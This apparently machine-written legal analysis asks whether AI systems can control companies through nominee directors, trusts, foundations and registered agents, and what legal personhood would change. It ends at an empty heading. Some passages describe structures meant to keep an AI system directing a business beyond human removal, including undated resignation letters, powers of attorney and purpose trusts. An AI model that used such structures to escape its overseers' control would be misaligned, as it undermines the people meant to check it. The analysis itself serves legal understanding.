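# Whether AI systems can control companies through human directors, trustees and registered agents, and what legal personhood would change

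## What a company is and who may act for it

An AI system can direct a company today. A human director can follow software on every decision and sign whatever it drafts, and the same software can place the company's orders without anyone reading them. But an AI system cannot lawfully hold most of the company's offices, and it has no rights of its own. It owns no shares, cannot go to court, and has no remedy if the people around it stop following its output. An AI-directed company, meaning one whose decisions an AI system in fact makes, is therefore an otherwise ordinary company.

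### Legal persons, and how a company acts

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Most legal systems recognise two kinds, as the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026). Human beings are natural persons simply because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human things to which a state has granted rights and duties. Companies are the most common, but the category also includes governments, religious bodies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. So a legislature could add AI systems to the list, but Jung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations* (2024) found no jurisdiction that recognises "e-personhood" on a par with human or company personhood.

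Legal personhood is a set of capacities, and a state can grant some without the others. In *Autonomous Organizations*, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern uses the term only for the basic private-law capacities to make contracts, own property, sue and be sued, and employ people or work for them. A company can have these capacities without being able to marry, and whether it also has a right to free speech is a separate question.

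A company has no body or mind with which to use these capacities, so people have to act for it. Agency law makes this possible by linking a principal (here the company), an agent who acts on the principal's behalf and subject to its control, and the outsiders with whom the agent deals. When a purchasing manager orders steel for a carmaker, the carmaker, not the manager, owes the price. The manager owes the carmaker loyalty. Westbrook (2024) doubts that modern business could exist without agency law or something like it. An "AI agent", meaning software that pursues a goal without routine supervision, is not an agent in this legal sense, for reasons given below in the discussion of contracts.

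Several kinds of people act for a company or decide who will. The owners of a corporation are its shareholders. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC), a US form that runs mostly on a private contract among them, are its members. Under section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* in the Delaware Code, which matters because many US companies register in Delaware, a corporation's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. Officers, such as a chief executive or a secretary, do the daily work under the board.

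An LLC does not need a board. By default, its members run it and vote in proportion to their shares of the profits, but their contract (the operating agreement) can give the job to a manager. Every US company must also name a registered agent, a person or firm that receives lawsuits and official mail for it. A trustee is usually outside the company. Trustees legally own property that they must use for named beneficiaries or a stated purpose, and if that property includes all the shares in a company, they can choose its directors.

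### Three things that "control" can mean

Suppose a small Delaware corporation imports lamp parts. A woman is its only director and her brother owns all the shares. An AI system picks the suppliers, sets the prices and drafts the contracts, and in two years the director has never overruled it. Each of the three controls the company in a different sense. The director has the legal authority to manage it, her brother has the power to elect the director, and the AI system in practice makes the everyday business decisions.

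Because a sole director holds the office, her vote is the board's decision and her signature binds the company. Under section 161 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a director's acts remain valid even if a defect in the appointment is discovered afterwards, so outsiders can generally rely on them.

In Delaware, the holders of a majority of a company's shares can generally remove a director with or without cause, with exceptions for staggered boards and cumulative voting. This power doesn't let them dictate a particular business decision, though the threat of removal often achieves the same result. In an LLC, the operating agreement can go further and specify who may instruct the manager and on what. It can even give rights to an outsider who never signed it, but under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* that outsider has to be a "person", which software is not.

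The AI system has power only because she does what it proposes. People have long held power in this way too. UK law calls someone whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow a shadow director, and for some offences counts that person as an officer of the company. This position can carry more practical power than either of the others, but it is also the easiest to lose. The brother has a right to sack his sister, whereas she owes the system no duty and can switch it off, and anyone who objected could complain at most of harm to the company.

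Somebody configured the lamp company's system, and a director who obeys it may really be following whoever writes its standing instructions. So it still makes sense to ask which human is behind the company (in legal terms, its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it), even when the director takes instructions from a program.

### Who may hold each office

Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation statute requires a board of one or more directors, each a natural person. Section 141(a) lets a corporation's founding certificate move the board's powers elsewhere, but only to another "person or persons". California and Nevada also require human directors, and Nevada requires them to be at least 18, according to a corporate-law blog post, *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. Under current law, a corporation that elected a program as a director would leave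 the seat vacant. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, thinks the requirement is largely a product of history and fits poorly with American freedom of contract, and proposes letting corporations choose AI systems or other companies as directors.

The UK requires less. Under section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006*, at least one of a company's directors must be a natural person. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, any legal person can fill the other seats, including another company. If no human is on the board, the government can direct the company to appoint one within a period of one to three months, and failing to comply is an offence.

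The rule guarantees a human director, but three corporate directors can outvote one human. Section 156A, which Parliament has passed, would void every appointment of a non-human director, subject to exceptions. But the section is in force only "for specified purposes", and the outline plan for Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* reforms, updated in August 2026, still gives no date for the restrictions. Once they take effect, only UK entities will be able to serve as corporate directors, and all of their own directors will have to be humans with verified identities.

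In France, a company may sit on another company's board, but it must name a permanent representative. Under Article L225-20 of the Commercial Code, as translated by French Business Law, the representative has the same obligations and the same civil and criminal liability as a director serving in their own name, so there is always a person whom prosecutors can charge. The company that appointed the representative is also liable.

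Germany, Switzerland and Hungary require human directors, while France and England allow companies to serve as directors. Jung considers a robot director's appointment void in both groups, because an AI system is neither a human nor a company. He adds that even an all-human board in Germany or Switzerland must decide strategy, organisation and oversight itself and cannot delegate those decisions to a machine.

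Delaware's LLC law is far looser. A manager is any "person" whom the operating agreement names, and the statute defines a person to include natural persons, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and "any other individual or entity". An LLC can therefore have a second LLC as its manager, and the second can have a third. Neither that definition nor the management rule in section 18-402 of the *Limited Liability Company Act* requires a human anywhere along the chain. A manager may also delegate all of its powers, which a Swiss board may not, although the statute again describes the recipients as "persons". The argument that a program is an "entity" within the catch-all looks weak, because every item before it in the list is something that the law already recognises as a holder of rights.

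Most company offices are reserved for natural persons, but section 142 of the Delaware Code has no such rule for officers. It leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws and board. A corporation could therefore list a program as its "chief pricing officer", but the title would only be a label. The program could not be a party to an employment contract or owe the company any duty, and section 142 is worded throughout as though an officer is a person.

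A registered agent may be an individual resident in Delaware, a firm, or the LLC itself. An individual must be generally present at a fixed place in the state, and a firm must keep an office there that is generally open, so that someone can deliver a lawsuit. The law needs no special eligibility rule to keep software from being an owner or trustee, because both roles consist of holding property, which software cannot do. Bayern grants that the title to a house cannot be in a robot's name, and the same is true of a share.

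Bayern thinks this settles little in practice. He argues that software can gain every capacity of a legal person by "inhabiting" an LLC whose agreement gives legal effect to the program's decisions, and he would extend this to memberless LLCs, which continue to exist without an owner. Whether this works under LLC statutes is much disputed. Even if it does, the LLC owns the house, and the software has no claim to it.

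### How software can already make contracts

If the lamp company's AI system orders 300 brass fittings and a wholesaler's system accepts the order while everyone at both firms is asleep, the firms have a contract in nearly all of the United States. The governing text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states to adopt. According to the law firm Proskauer, in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia.

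The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. Section 14 provides that two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms resulted. A program can also form a contract with a human, such as a customer who clicks "agree". According to the official comment, the intention a contract requires "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This answers the old objection that a machine intends nothing and so cannot form a contract. The lamp company meant to buy fittings when it set the system running, and the law does not require it to form a new intention for each order.

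Section 14 establishes that a contract exists, and section 9 determines who owes the money. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of proof, including evidence from passwords and other security procedures. According to the prefatory note, the actions of machines bind the people who use them, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. The comment on the definition of an electronic agent calls it a "tool" of the person who uses it.

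In the comment, the drafters justify the rule partly on the ground that a tool has no volition of its own. But they also imagine programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and rewriting their instructions. If such programs appeared, the drafters wrote in 1999, courts might construe the definition to take account of the new capabilities. Much software now fits their description. Chesterman still reads the law to mean that a program's error binds its user as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The user's decision to deploy the system seems a stronger basis for that result, because it applies whether or not the system has something like volition.

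The Delaware Code's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show this agreement. It also excludes transactions to the extent that the state's corporation, LLC or statutory trust laws govern them. So the lamp company's system can buy fittings under the Act but cannot rely on it to cast a director's vote. Under the *General Corporation Law*, a human director can consent in advance to a board action, with the consent taking effect on a later event. It must take effect within 60 days, and the director can revoke it until it does. The wording does not prevent that event from being a program's output. The equivalent provision for LLC managers has no 60-day limit.

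Under current law, an AI system is a tool of whoever uses it and the property of whoever owns it. Powell explains that a principal or an agent must be a person, and that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, treats computer programs as instrumentalities of their users. Some US states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood by statute. An AI system's lack of legal personhood also makes it harder for companies to blame it. In the 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

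Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite that case and accept the principle, but they doubt that it is enough once agents from many organisations deal with one another. The technical protocols that agents now use to identify themselves can show that an agent exists and that some system authorised it, but not which legal person is responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. The lamp company's wholesaler knows whom to invoice. If an agent places an order without giving a company's name, section 9 still attributes the order to someone, but the wholesaler has to find out who.

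## Human nominee directors who follow an AI system's instructions

A nominee director holds a director's seat and acts on someone else's instructions. Investors, parent companies and development banks openly appoint nominees to look after their interests, and countries that require a resident director in effect force foreign owners to hire one. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman 2022), a report for the World Bank and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes a continuum from these independent representatives to people who know nothing about the company and only sell their signatures. An AI system that runs a company through a human director needs someone close to the signature-selling end.

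A hypothetical small online business sells a subscription tool for converting invoices. It has $100,000 in assets, of which $70,000 is in the bank and the rest is code, a domain name and customer contracts. An AI system writes the code, sets the prices, answers the customers and decides what to buy. The company's only director is a woman who receives $400 a month to sign what the system sends her. The operator, a man who configured the system and pays for its computing, no longer looks at what it does. The company is English unless another place is named.

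### From the system's output to a binding contract

The system compares quotes and recommends moving the business to a new hosting provider on a one-year, $18,000 contract. It fills in the provider's standard form and drafts a one-paragraph board decision. The company has not yet decided anything, and the system's output has the same legal standing as unread advice from a consultant.

The sole director makes the board's decision by signing the paragraph, then signs the provider's form on the company's behalf. Section 43 of the Companies Act allows anyone acting under a company's authority to make a contract for it, so once the provider has signed too, the company owes $18,000. Neither the director nor the operator owes it personally. The provider doesn't need to ask who proposed the move. Section 40 protects outsiders who deal with directors in good faith even from limits in the company's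 constitution, which are easier for them to discover than a private promise to follow a program.

If the provider had taken orders through a website, the system could have placed the order itself. The director's signature matters most when a bank, a registry or a cautious supplier wants a person to sign, and the system cannot overrule her if she refuses.

### The nominee's paperwork, and who could enforce it

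People who hire nominees have long worried about disobedience, and the trade has standard documents to guard against it. *How the nominee trick works*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes three: a promise to obey, a general power of attorney, and an undated resignation letter. *Signatures for Sale* describes an English shell company that one author bought for research, whose nominee director had already signed the power of attorney and the resignation letter. A bank mandate, which tells the bank whose payment orders to follow, often matters just as much.

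The promise to obey is usually part of a service agreement. In a 2010 declaration that ICIJ reproduces, the nominee undertakes to act only "upon instruction from the beneficial owners". The invoice company's agreement could refer to the AI system's output instead, but the system could not be a party, so the director would make her promise to the operator or to the company. If she made it to the company, she would decide whether the company sued her for breaking it. The operator could claim damages if he was a party and could prove a loss of his own. A court would be unlikely to order her to obey, since directors have a duty to exercise their own judgment. These agreements also protect the nominee. TMF Group's *Terms and Conditions* (2015), which cover directorship services, let each director and employee who does the work rely on the terms personally.

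A general power of attorney authorises its holder to act for the company, so it privately gives the holder the control that the public register attributes to the director. ICIJ's example, signed in 2005, gave a man in Moscow power to open bank accounts, sign contracts and collect debts for a British Virgin Islands company. The holder can act without the director, so he doesn't need to enforce anything against her. But the holder has to be a person. *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world* (Précsényi, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the International Telecommunication Union, lists a "digital power of attorney" for AI agents as missing. An AI system's operator could hold the power and let the system act in his name. The director could usually revoke the power on the company's behalf, unless it secured a debt owed to the operator or some other interest of his.

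Anyone who sets up a channel for instructions bears some of the risk that bad instructions will come through it. In a British Virgin Islands case that later reached the Privy Council, the territory's final court of appeal, a registered agent had issued a power of attorney and sale documents. The company's owner had set up an arrangement in which he expected the agent to rely on another man's instructions. The trial judge held that the agent had therefore breached no duty to the owner, and had not unreasonably ignored warning signs. An operator who tells a director to sign whatever an AI system sends would be badly placed to complain if someone hijacked the system or it malfunctioned.

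Whoever holds a director's undated resignation letter can remove the director by filling in a date. Nielson and Sharman point out that owners can use it to dismiss a nominee retroactively, although a false date cannot change who was in office when the company signed a contract. The AI system could store and send the letter, but only as the tool of the person to whom the director gave it. In the invoice company, using the letter would leave the board empty, and the company could not sign the next hosting contract until its shareholders had appointed another director.

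A bank mandate is a company's instruction to its bank about who can sign for its account. If it names the operator as the only signatory, the director cannot simply log in and empty the account, but she can change the mandate. A lawyer for Jesse Hester, a professional nominee, told the reporters behind ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All* that his client "can alter bank mandates", enter into contracts and resign. The AI system only has access through someone else's login details, which the bank can cancel when the company asks.

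### Keeping a director in line without a court

The operator is left with practical pressure, such as stopping her $400 a month. The threat of losing that pay might keep a bored director signing, but it would do little against a dishonest one, since the $70,000 in the bank is more than fourteen years of her fees. If the fees come out of the company's account, she may also be able to keep paying herself.

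Information gives the system a stronger hold over the director. She has never run the business, so she depends on the system for information about which customers are about to leave and how the code works. If it also holds the passwords for the servers and the domain name, she may be unable to keep the product online without it. But those accounts belong to the company, so she can ask each supplier, on the company's behalf, to reset the passwords. She can also sue the operator for the company if he withholds its property, while the system has no equivalent right against her.

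If a nominee director refuses to follow the AI system's instructions, the last resort is to replace her, which requires a shareholder vote. Software cannot own the shares, though a nominee shareholder might hold them for its purposes. The system therefore has influence over the director only while a person or company is willing to act on its behalf. Otherwise, it relies on her habit of following its instructions.

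Nominees sometimes defy the owners they act for. After the death of Ferdinand Marcos, the former dictator of the Philippines, the people who held his embezzled wealth in Switzerland apparently took control of much of it, against his family's wishes. Nielson and Sharman conclude that owners who use nominees have to trade secrecy against control. They also describe a lawyer who was nominee director for an owner who had a mental breakdown and began to issue plainly harmful instructions. The lawyer used his powers as a director to ignore them until the owner recovered. In an AI-directed company, this ability to refuse is arguably the main benefit of having a human director, and the usual nominee paperwork is designed to weaken it.

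### The duty to decide

Section 173 of the Companies Act requires a director to exercise independent judgment, but she may follow an agreement, properly made by the company, that restricts the directors' future discretion, or act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. The invoice company's articles might therefore require its director to follow the system. That could give her a defence under section 173, but she would still owe separate duties to promote the company's success and to use reasonable care. If the system proposed paying $18,000 for hosting that was plainly worth $2,000, the articles would not excuse her for approving the payment.

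A director does not breach her duties by taking advice from software. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) cites a 2025 PwC survey of 638 US directors, in which 35% reported that their boards had already brought AI into their oversight work. A director can agree with a system every time if she has considered each proposal and could have refused it, but she risks breaching her duties once she stops considering them.

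*Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp* (2015) concerned a Mr Taylor, the sole director of a mutual fund that held money raised from Ecuadorian depositors. According to the Privy Council's summary, he entered into a series of securities transactions in 1995 and 1996 on the instructions of the people who controlled the wider group, without exercising any independent judgment about the fund's interests. In a passage reproduced in vLex's *Central Bank Of Ecuador And Others v Conticorp SA And Others*, the Privy Council held that a nominee may not surrender his discretion, "however paltry the amount he may be paid", so a fee of only $400 a month would be no defence.

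The Privy Council held, however, that the fund could recover $191m from the people who gave Taylor his instructions, as JHA's *Privy Council reverses findings of fact in dishonesty case* reports. It asked whether they could honestly have believed that the transactions were in the fund's interests. It is unclear how a court would apply that test to the invoice company's operator, who may have no belief about the hosting contract because he has never heard of it. A court might look instead at what he knew when he told the director to sign everything.

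Delaware's courts object to a board that abdicates its role under section 141(a). Directors may take advice and delegate tasks, but may not bind themselves to let somebody else make the board's decisions. Litigation over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, tested how far a contract can limit a board's control. According to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, an agreement made around the time the bank went public gave its founder, through a partnership, rights to approve board actions. A pension fund that had owned shares since 2014 sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the agreement invalid on its face because, according to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), it interfered with the board's management of the company.

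The legislature responded the same year with section 122(18), which lets a corporation make contracts with current or prospective shareholders that restrict its own actions or require someone's approval for them, despite section 141(a). *Staring into the Void(able)* (Seidel, Kernisky and Molinoff, 2026) says the section had already softened the ruling by the time the Delaware Supreme Court decided the appeal in January 2026. The court reversed the Chancery judgment because the fund had sued too late, nearly ten years after the agreement was signed. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide whether the founder's rights were valid or rule on the substance of the amendment.

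Delay mattered because the court treated the provisions as voidable, not void. A void act can be challenged at any time, and no later approval can cure it. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, explain that a challenger who wants a provision declared void must show that the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result.

If the invoice company were a Delaware corporation, section 122(18) could let it give the operator, as a shareholder, a veto over the hosting contract. It could not give the AI system a veto, because the agreement must be with a shareholder. The section applies to actions that the agreement specifies, so it does not easily cover a general promise to do whatever a program recommends in future. The director would keep her fiduciary duties whatever the corporation had promised. *Moelis* also suggests that a doubtful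 agreement can stand for years if nobody sues, and a company with one contented shareholder may have nobody who wants to sue, at least until it becomes insolvent.

### Directors in name only

In January 1999 the High Court in Manchester disqualified Philip Croshaw, who lived on the Channel Island of Sark, from acting as a director of any UK company (reported as *Official Receiver v Vass*). According to Piggott (1999), in *Stamping out the Sark Lark*, Croshaw had lent his name to 3,378 companies for £50 to £400 each. One of them, a car-hire firm called Oldham Vehicle Contracts, had collapsed with debts of £570,000. He held posts in 1,312 other UK companies, and 16 of his companies had already gone into some form of liquidation.

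Croshaw broke no law by holding so many directorships, but Mr Justice Blackburne, quoted by ICIJ, would not tolerate a person who takes them on and "then totally abrogates responsibility". Croshaw was also convicted of five criminal offences in connection with another company, Invincible Industrial Chemicals, although he did not know what it had done.

Neville Taylor received £266,914 from a firm called Atherton Corporate to become the sole director of more than 400 companies, according to the Insolvency Service's *Nine-year ban for director of more than 400 companies*. His ban began in January 2025 and is based on his conduct at 12 of them. After those 12 stopped trading and before they entered liquidation, he made little or no attempt to secure their records and assets. Their last accounts showed £8.28 million in assets, but the liquidators could identify only about £676,000.

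The invoice company's director has only one directorship, which counts in her favour. But if the company failed and a liquidator found that she had never asked a question about anything she signed, her position would look much like that of nominees with many directorships. The resemblance would be closer if an operator put one person in charge of 200 AI-directed companies, which is the cheap way to do it. Using a company as the director of all 200 would not avoid the problem. Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall* summarises a 2006 case in which the court banned one man from acting as a director for four years. The court also observed that the government could petition to wind up a corporate director that amassed directorships and then seek to disqualify the people who ran it.

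Disqualifying a nominee removes the human but leaves the software running, so the operator can hire a replacement. Disqualification also depends on someone bringing a case. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the duty to act in the company's best interests covers decisions about AI like any other, but is rarely enforced. After the Croshaw ruling, which British ministers called a "fatal blow" to the nominee trade, ICIJ found Sark's nominees working in Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius, Vanuatu and Nevis. Nielson and Sharman consider nominees who live abroad largely out of reach of the UK authorities.

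New Zealand had more success. In 2009, Thai police found North Korean weapons on a plane leased by a New Zealand company whose only director was a recent immigrant paid $15 a signature. A court convicted her of 74 counts of making false statements but imposed no penalty, and no one at the firm that hired her faced charges. In 2014 the country began to require a resident director and set up a team to check the firms that form companies. When Nielson and Sharman tried to form a company there in 2018, local firms refused to supply nominees because of the liability, and the use of New Zealand shell companies in international crime seems to have dropped. A rule requiring a human director can work if the director risks a penalty.

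### Whether the software or its operator is a shadow director

UK law can also hold shadow directors liable. Section 251 of the Companies Act defines a shadow director as a "person" whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. The invoice company's director is accustomed to following the AI system's instructions, so the system would fit the definition if it were a person. HMRC's *National Minimum Wage Manual*, the tax authority's internal guidance, lists individuals and companies as possible shadow directors, and software is neither. Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed AI bots as shadow directors in his lecture. In Australia, only an individual aged 18 or over may be appointed a director. Even if a court interpreted "person" to include the AI system, it would achieve very little, because the system has no money to pay a judgment and a ban would not affect it.

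The operator is a better candidate for shadow director. His standing instruction to sign whatever the system sends is itself a direction, and the director follows it every time she signs. CMS's *Shadow directors* describes a Court of Appeal decision that supports this reading. The decision requires only real influence over the company's affairs, which must cover its core activities but not everything it does. However, Witney considers it "actually quite hard" to become a shadow director, because the directors must act on the person's instructions and not merely seek advice. The operator could also argue that he never instructed anyone to change hosting providers.

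His argument seems weak while he can still rewrite the system's goals or switch it off, because the director is then obeying a tool he controls. It gets stronger the longer he leaves the system alone. If he dies and the system keeps running on prepaid computing, no living person is giving the directions, and the nominee director, who is paid $400 a month, is the only person left whom a court could hold to a director's duties. The firm that supplied the underlying model is a poor substitute because it probably doesn't know the company exists.

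If the operator qualifies as a shadow director, he owes the general duties of a director so far as they can apply to him. Company Law Club's *Shadow directors* explains that courts can impose the same liabilities on him as if he had been formally appointed. He might also be a de facto director, someone who acts as a director without a valid appointment. The Court of Appeal's test in *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999) is whether the individual has "assumed the status and functions of a company director". An operator who negotiated with the hosting provider in the company's name might meet that test, but one who only wrote a prompt probably would not.

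Under section 251, a parent company is not a shadow director of its subsidiary, for the purposes of the general duties, merely because the subsidiary's directors are accustomed to follow its instructions. An operator who ran the system through a parent company could therefore keep that company free of those duties. This exception does not apply to the separate definitions of shadow director in the insolvency and disqualification statutes. Section 156A, which bans non-human directors, is not yet fully in force. It would preserve the liability of anyone who acts as a shadow director without being eligible to be a director, but it too applies only to a "person" (*A company's directors* contains both sections).

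### A human-controlled company above the AI

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, May 2026) proposes making this arrangement open and permanent through a "proxy agency", a European limited company whose day-to-day operations are directed by an AI system. The company makes the contracts and holds the assets. Its owner and formal director is a holding company controlled by a human with fiduciary duties. The holding company can veto the system's decisions or shut it down. Brensing chose Cyprus and Malta as suitable locations because they allow one company to be the director of another.

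The operating company's articles would commit half of its net profit to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. The company would keep the other half. The articles would bar it from working on weapons and require it to publish quarterly reports, undergo an outside audit every year and keep secured logs of its significant decisions. A serious breach, such as a crime or a security failure that compromised its finances, would immediately suspend the system's autonomy, and the holding company would take direct control.

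This design improves on the invoice company because nobody pretends that the human runs the business, and the human has an explicit power to refuse instructions instead of having promised not to refuse. But it only moves the nominee problem up one level. If the person in charge of the holding company never reads the logs or uses the veto, that person is in the same position as the woman who signs for $400 a month, with an extra company in between. Brensing describes the holding company as bearing ultimate legal liability, but it is a company too, and he relies on courts being willing to look through it when someone has used the structure to evade legal obligations.

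There is no evidence yet of how the design would work. The pilot, a Cyprus limited company, was still "under development" when Brensing wrote, and he reports no contracts, revenue or vetoes. The design gives the AI system no rights against the humans above it, so it could not go to court if the holding company ignored the profit-sharing rule or shut it down on a whim. Brensing counts on publicity, outside review and possible legal costs to discourage that. The holding company owns the operating company, so whoever controls the holding company's shares controls the arrangement.

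## Shares and assets held for an AI system by nominees and trustees

Even if the invoice company's director always obeys the AI system, the shareholders can remove her by a simple majority vote under the Companies Act. The operator owns every share, so he could appoint a new director and tell them to delete the software. He could also sell the shares, or die and leave them to someone who would rather have the $70,000 in the bank. Anyone who wants an AI system to keep directing a company for years therefore needs an owner who will not use the shares against the system.

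### Nominee shareholders

The operator could transfer the shares to a nominee shareholder, a person whose name goes on the company's register but who holds the shares for someone else, the beneficiary. In English law this arrangement is normally a trust. The company counts the nominee's vote and pays her the dividends, but the beneficiary has a right to those dividends, can tell her how to vote and can usually have the shares transferred to him whenever he likes. If the operator is the beneficiary, little has changed, because he can take the shares back. So he might name the AI system as beneficiary instead.

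An AI system cannot be the beneficiary of shares or other assets held by a nominee or trustee, because software can neither own property nor sue. A beneficiary's interest is itself a kind of property, and it has value because its owner can sue the trustee.

English courts also require that someone be able to enforce a private trust. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* illustrates the rule with *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, which concerned a fund for purposes such as good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust void, in part because nobody could enforce it. A trust for an AI system would fail for the same reason, and the nominee would then ordinarily hold the shares for the operator who gave them to her.

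Legislatures have made an exception for pets. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) recounts that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley tried to leave $12 million to her Maltese, Trouble, and that a judge cut the sum to $2 million. Delaware Code's *Trust for care of an animal* (2006) validates a trust for particular animals alive when its creator dies, and ends it when the last of them dies. A trustee holds the money and spends it on the animals' care, so the animals own nothing. These statutes do not cover software. They would also fit it badly, because a program has no natural death and someone would have to decide which copy or version the trust was for.

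### Trusts for a purpose

Many US states allow a trust that has a purpose but no beneficiary, often under a version of section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. The invoice company's shares might go into a trust "to own the company and keep it running under its AI system". No court seems to have ruled on whether a purpose like that is valid. If it were, the trustee would own the shares and vote for directors willing to work with the system, and the operator could no longer sell the shares.

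How long such a trust could last depends on the state. The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* limits enforcement to 21 years. The Arizona Legislature's section of the same name allows 90 years, and the Maine Legislature's version leaves out the limit. In Minnesota and Arizona, a court may also find that a trust has more property than its purpose needs, and the surplus normally goes back to the trust's creator or the creator's heirs. A trust that collected large dividends from an AI-directed company could lose some of them this way.

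People already use purpose trusts to own ordinary businesses. Oregon State Bar (2025) materials describe "steward-ownership", in which the people who make a company's decisions do not directly benefit from higher profits and can weigh the interests of employees and others. They also describe some of section 409's restrictions as a problem for this use. Oregon passed its own stewardship trust law in 2019.

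Delaware's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, allows a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". Under it, receiving payments that further the purpose does not by itself make someone a beneficiary, so a cloud company that the trust paid to run the AI system would not gain a beneficiary's rights over the trust's property.

A purpose trust has an enforcer instead of a beneficiary, and the enforcer can take the trustee to court. The statutes require the enforcer to be a person. In Minnesota and Arizona, the enforcer is whoever the trust names, or otherwise someone a court chooses. Wyoming, according to FindLaw, adds trust advisers and trust protectors, who are people with powers to guide or check a trustee.

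An AI system could send the enforcer evidence that the trustee was misusing the shares, but if the enforcer ignored it, the system could do nothing more. If the trustee and the enforcer agreed to run the business without the system, there might be nobody left to object. If the enforcer became unable or unwilling to serve, the Court of Chancery could appoint a new one under Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020). That makes a purpose trust more durable than a nominee's promise, which may be worthless once the person who could enforce it has died. But the new enforcer would owe loyalty to the purpose as the trust's creator wrote it, even if the system's latest output conflicted with it.

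The Cayman Islands has allowed STAR trusts, named after its Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, since 1997. English law has no general equivalent. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, and can last indefinitely. It must have an enforcer, and only the enforcer may sue to uphold it, so human beneficiaries have no right to sue as beneficiaries. A STAR trust set up for an AI system therefore doesn't need a legal person as its beneficiary, but the system depends on the enforcer to uphold the trust.

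### Foundations

A foundation is usually a legal person that owns property itself, whereas a trust is a relationship between people. In *Fintech 2025*, the Cayman lawyer Ta (2025) recommends one kind of foundation, the Cayman foundation company, as an "AI-Driven Entity". Since an AI system cannot own anything, Ta advises creating a company to act as its principal. The foundation company can sign contracts, deal with banks and hold assets, and does not need shareholders.

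For the invoice business, that would remove the owner's vote to dismiss the director. A foundation company could own the shares in the English company, or run the business directly. It would still need directors, and Cayman law allows these to be other companies. To have no shareholders, it must also have at least one supervisor, a non-owner who can vote at its general meetings. Its constitution might require the directors and supervisors to follow the AI system's instructions, though the system could not enforce that either.

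### Trustees who take instructions

In a directed trust, the trust document gives someone other than the trustee the power to make certain decisions, such as how to invest or vote shares, and the trustee carries them out. The statutes make it hard to give an AI system this power, although the arrangement otherwise seems to suit one. The Delaware Code refers to "persons" with authority to direct a trustee and by default makes them fiduciaries, meaning they must act loyally for the trust. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a model law for the states, also requires the director to be a person. The AI system's operator could hold the power and pass on the system's recommendations, but the power and the duties would then be the operator's.

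In a footnote to *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum considers a trust that tells its trustee to follow a program's investment advice. He thinks the trustee would probably not breach the duty not to delegate, because the trust's creator can waive that duty and because the trustee is using an instrument, not handing the job to another person. He adds that the law might treat the program as part of the terms of the trust. On that reading, "vote the shares as the program recommends" is an instruction from the trust's creator, much like "vote the shares as the majority of the other shareholders do", and no one needs to decide whether the program is a person.

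A trustee who takes instructions must still refuse some of them. The Uniform Trust Code's original rule on directed trusts forbids a trustee to follow an instruction that is manifestly contrary to the trust's terms, or that the trustee knows would be a serious breach of the director's own duty to the trust. If the system told the trustee to sell the invoice company to a stranger for $1, the sale would be manifestly contrary to the terms of a trust that existed to keep the company running. Delaware is more lenient, since a trustee who obeys an authorised director is liable only for wilful misconduct.

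If the program is only a term of the trust, nobody on the other side owes a duty that could be breached, so there is no breach for the second test to detect. Under an older rule of trust law, a trustee may have to depart from the trust's terms when circumstances its creator did not foresee would make following them defeat the trust's purpose, and can ask a court for directions. Solum quotes the standard illustration from the *Second Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law. A man leaves money in trust with an order to invest it in bonds of the Imperial Russian government. After a revolution, the new regime repudiates the bonds, so the court will tell the trustee not to buy them.

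### Solum's AI trustee

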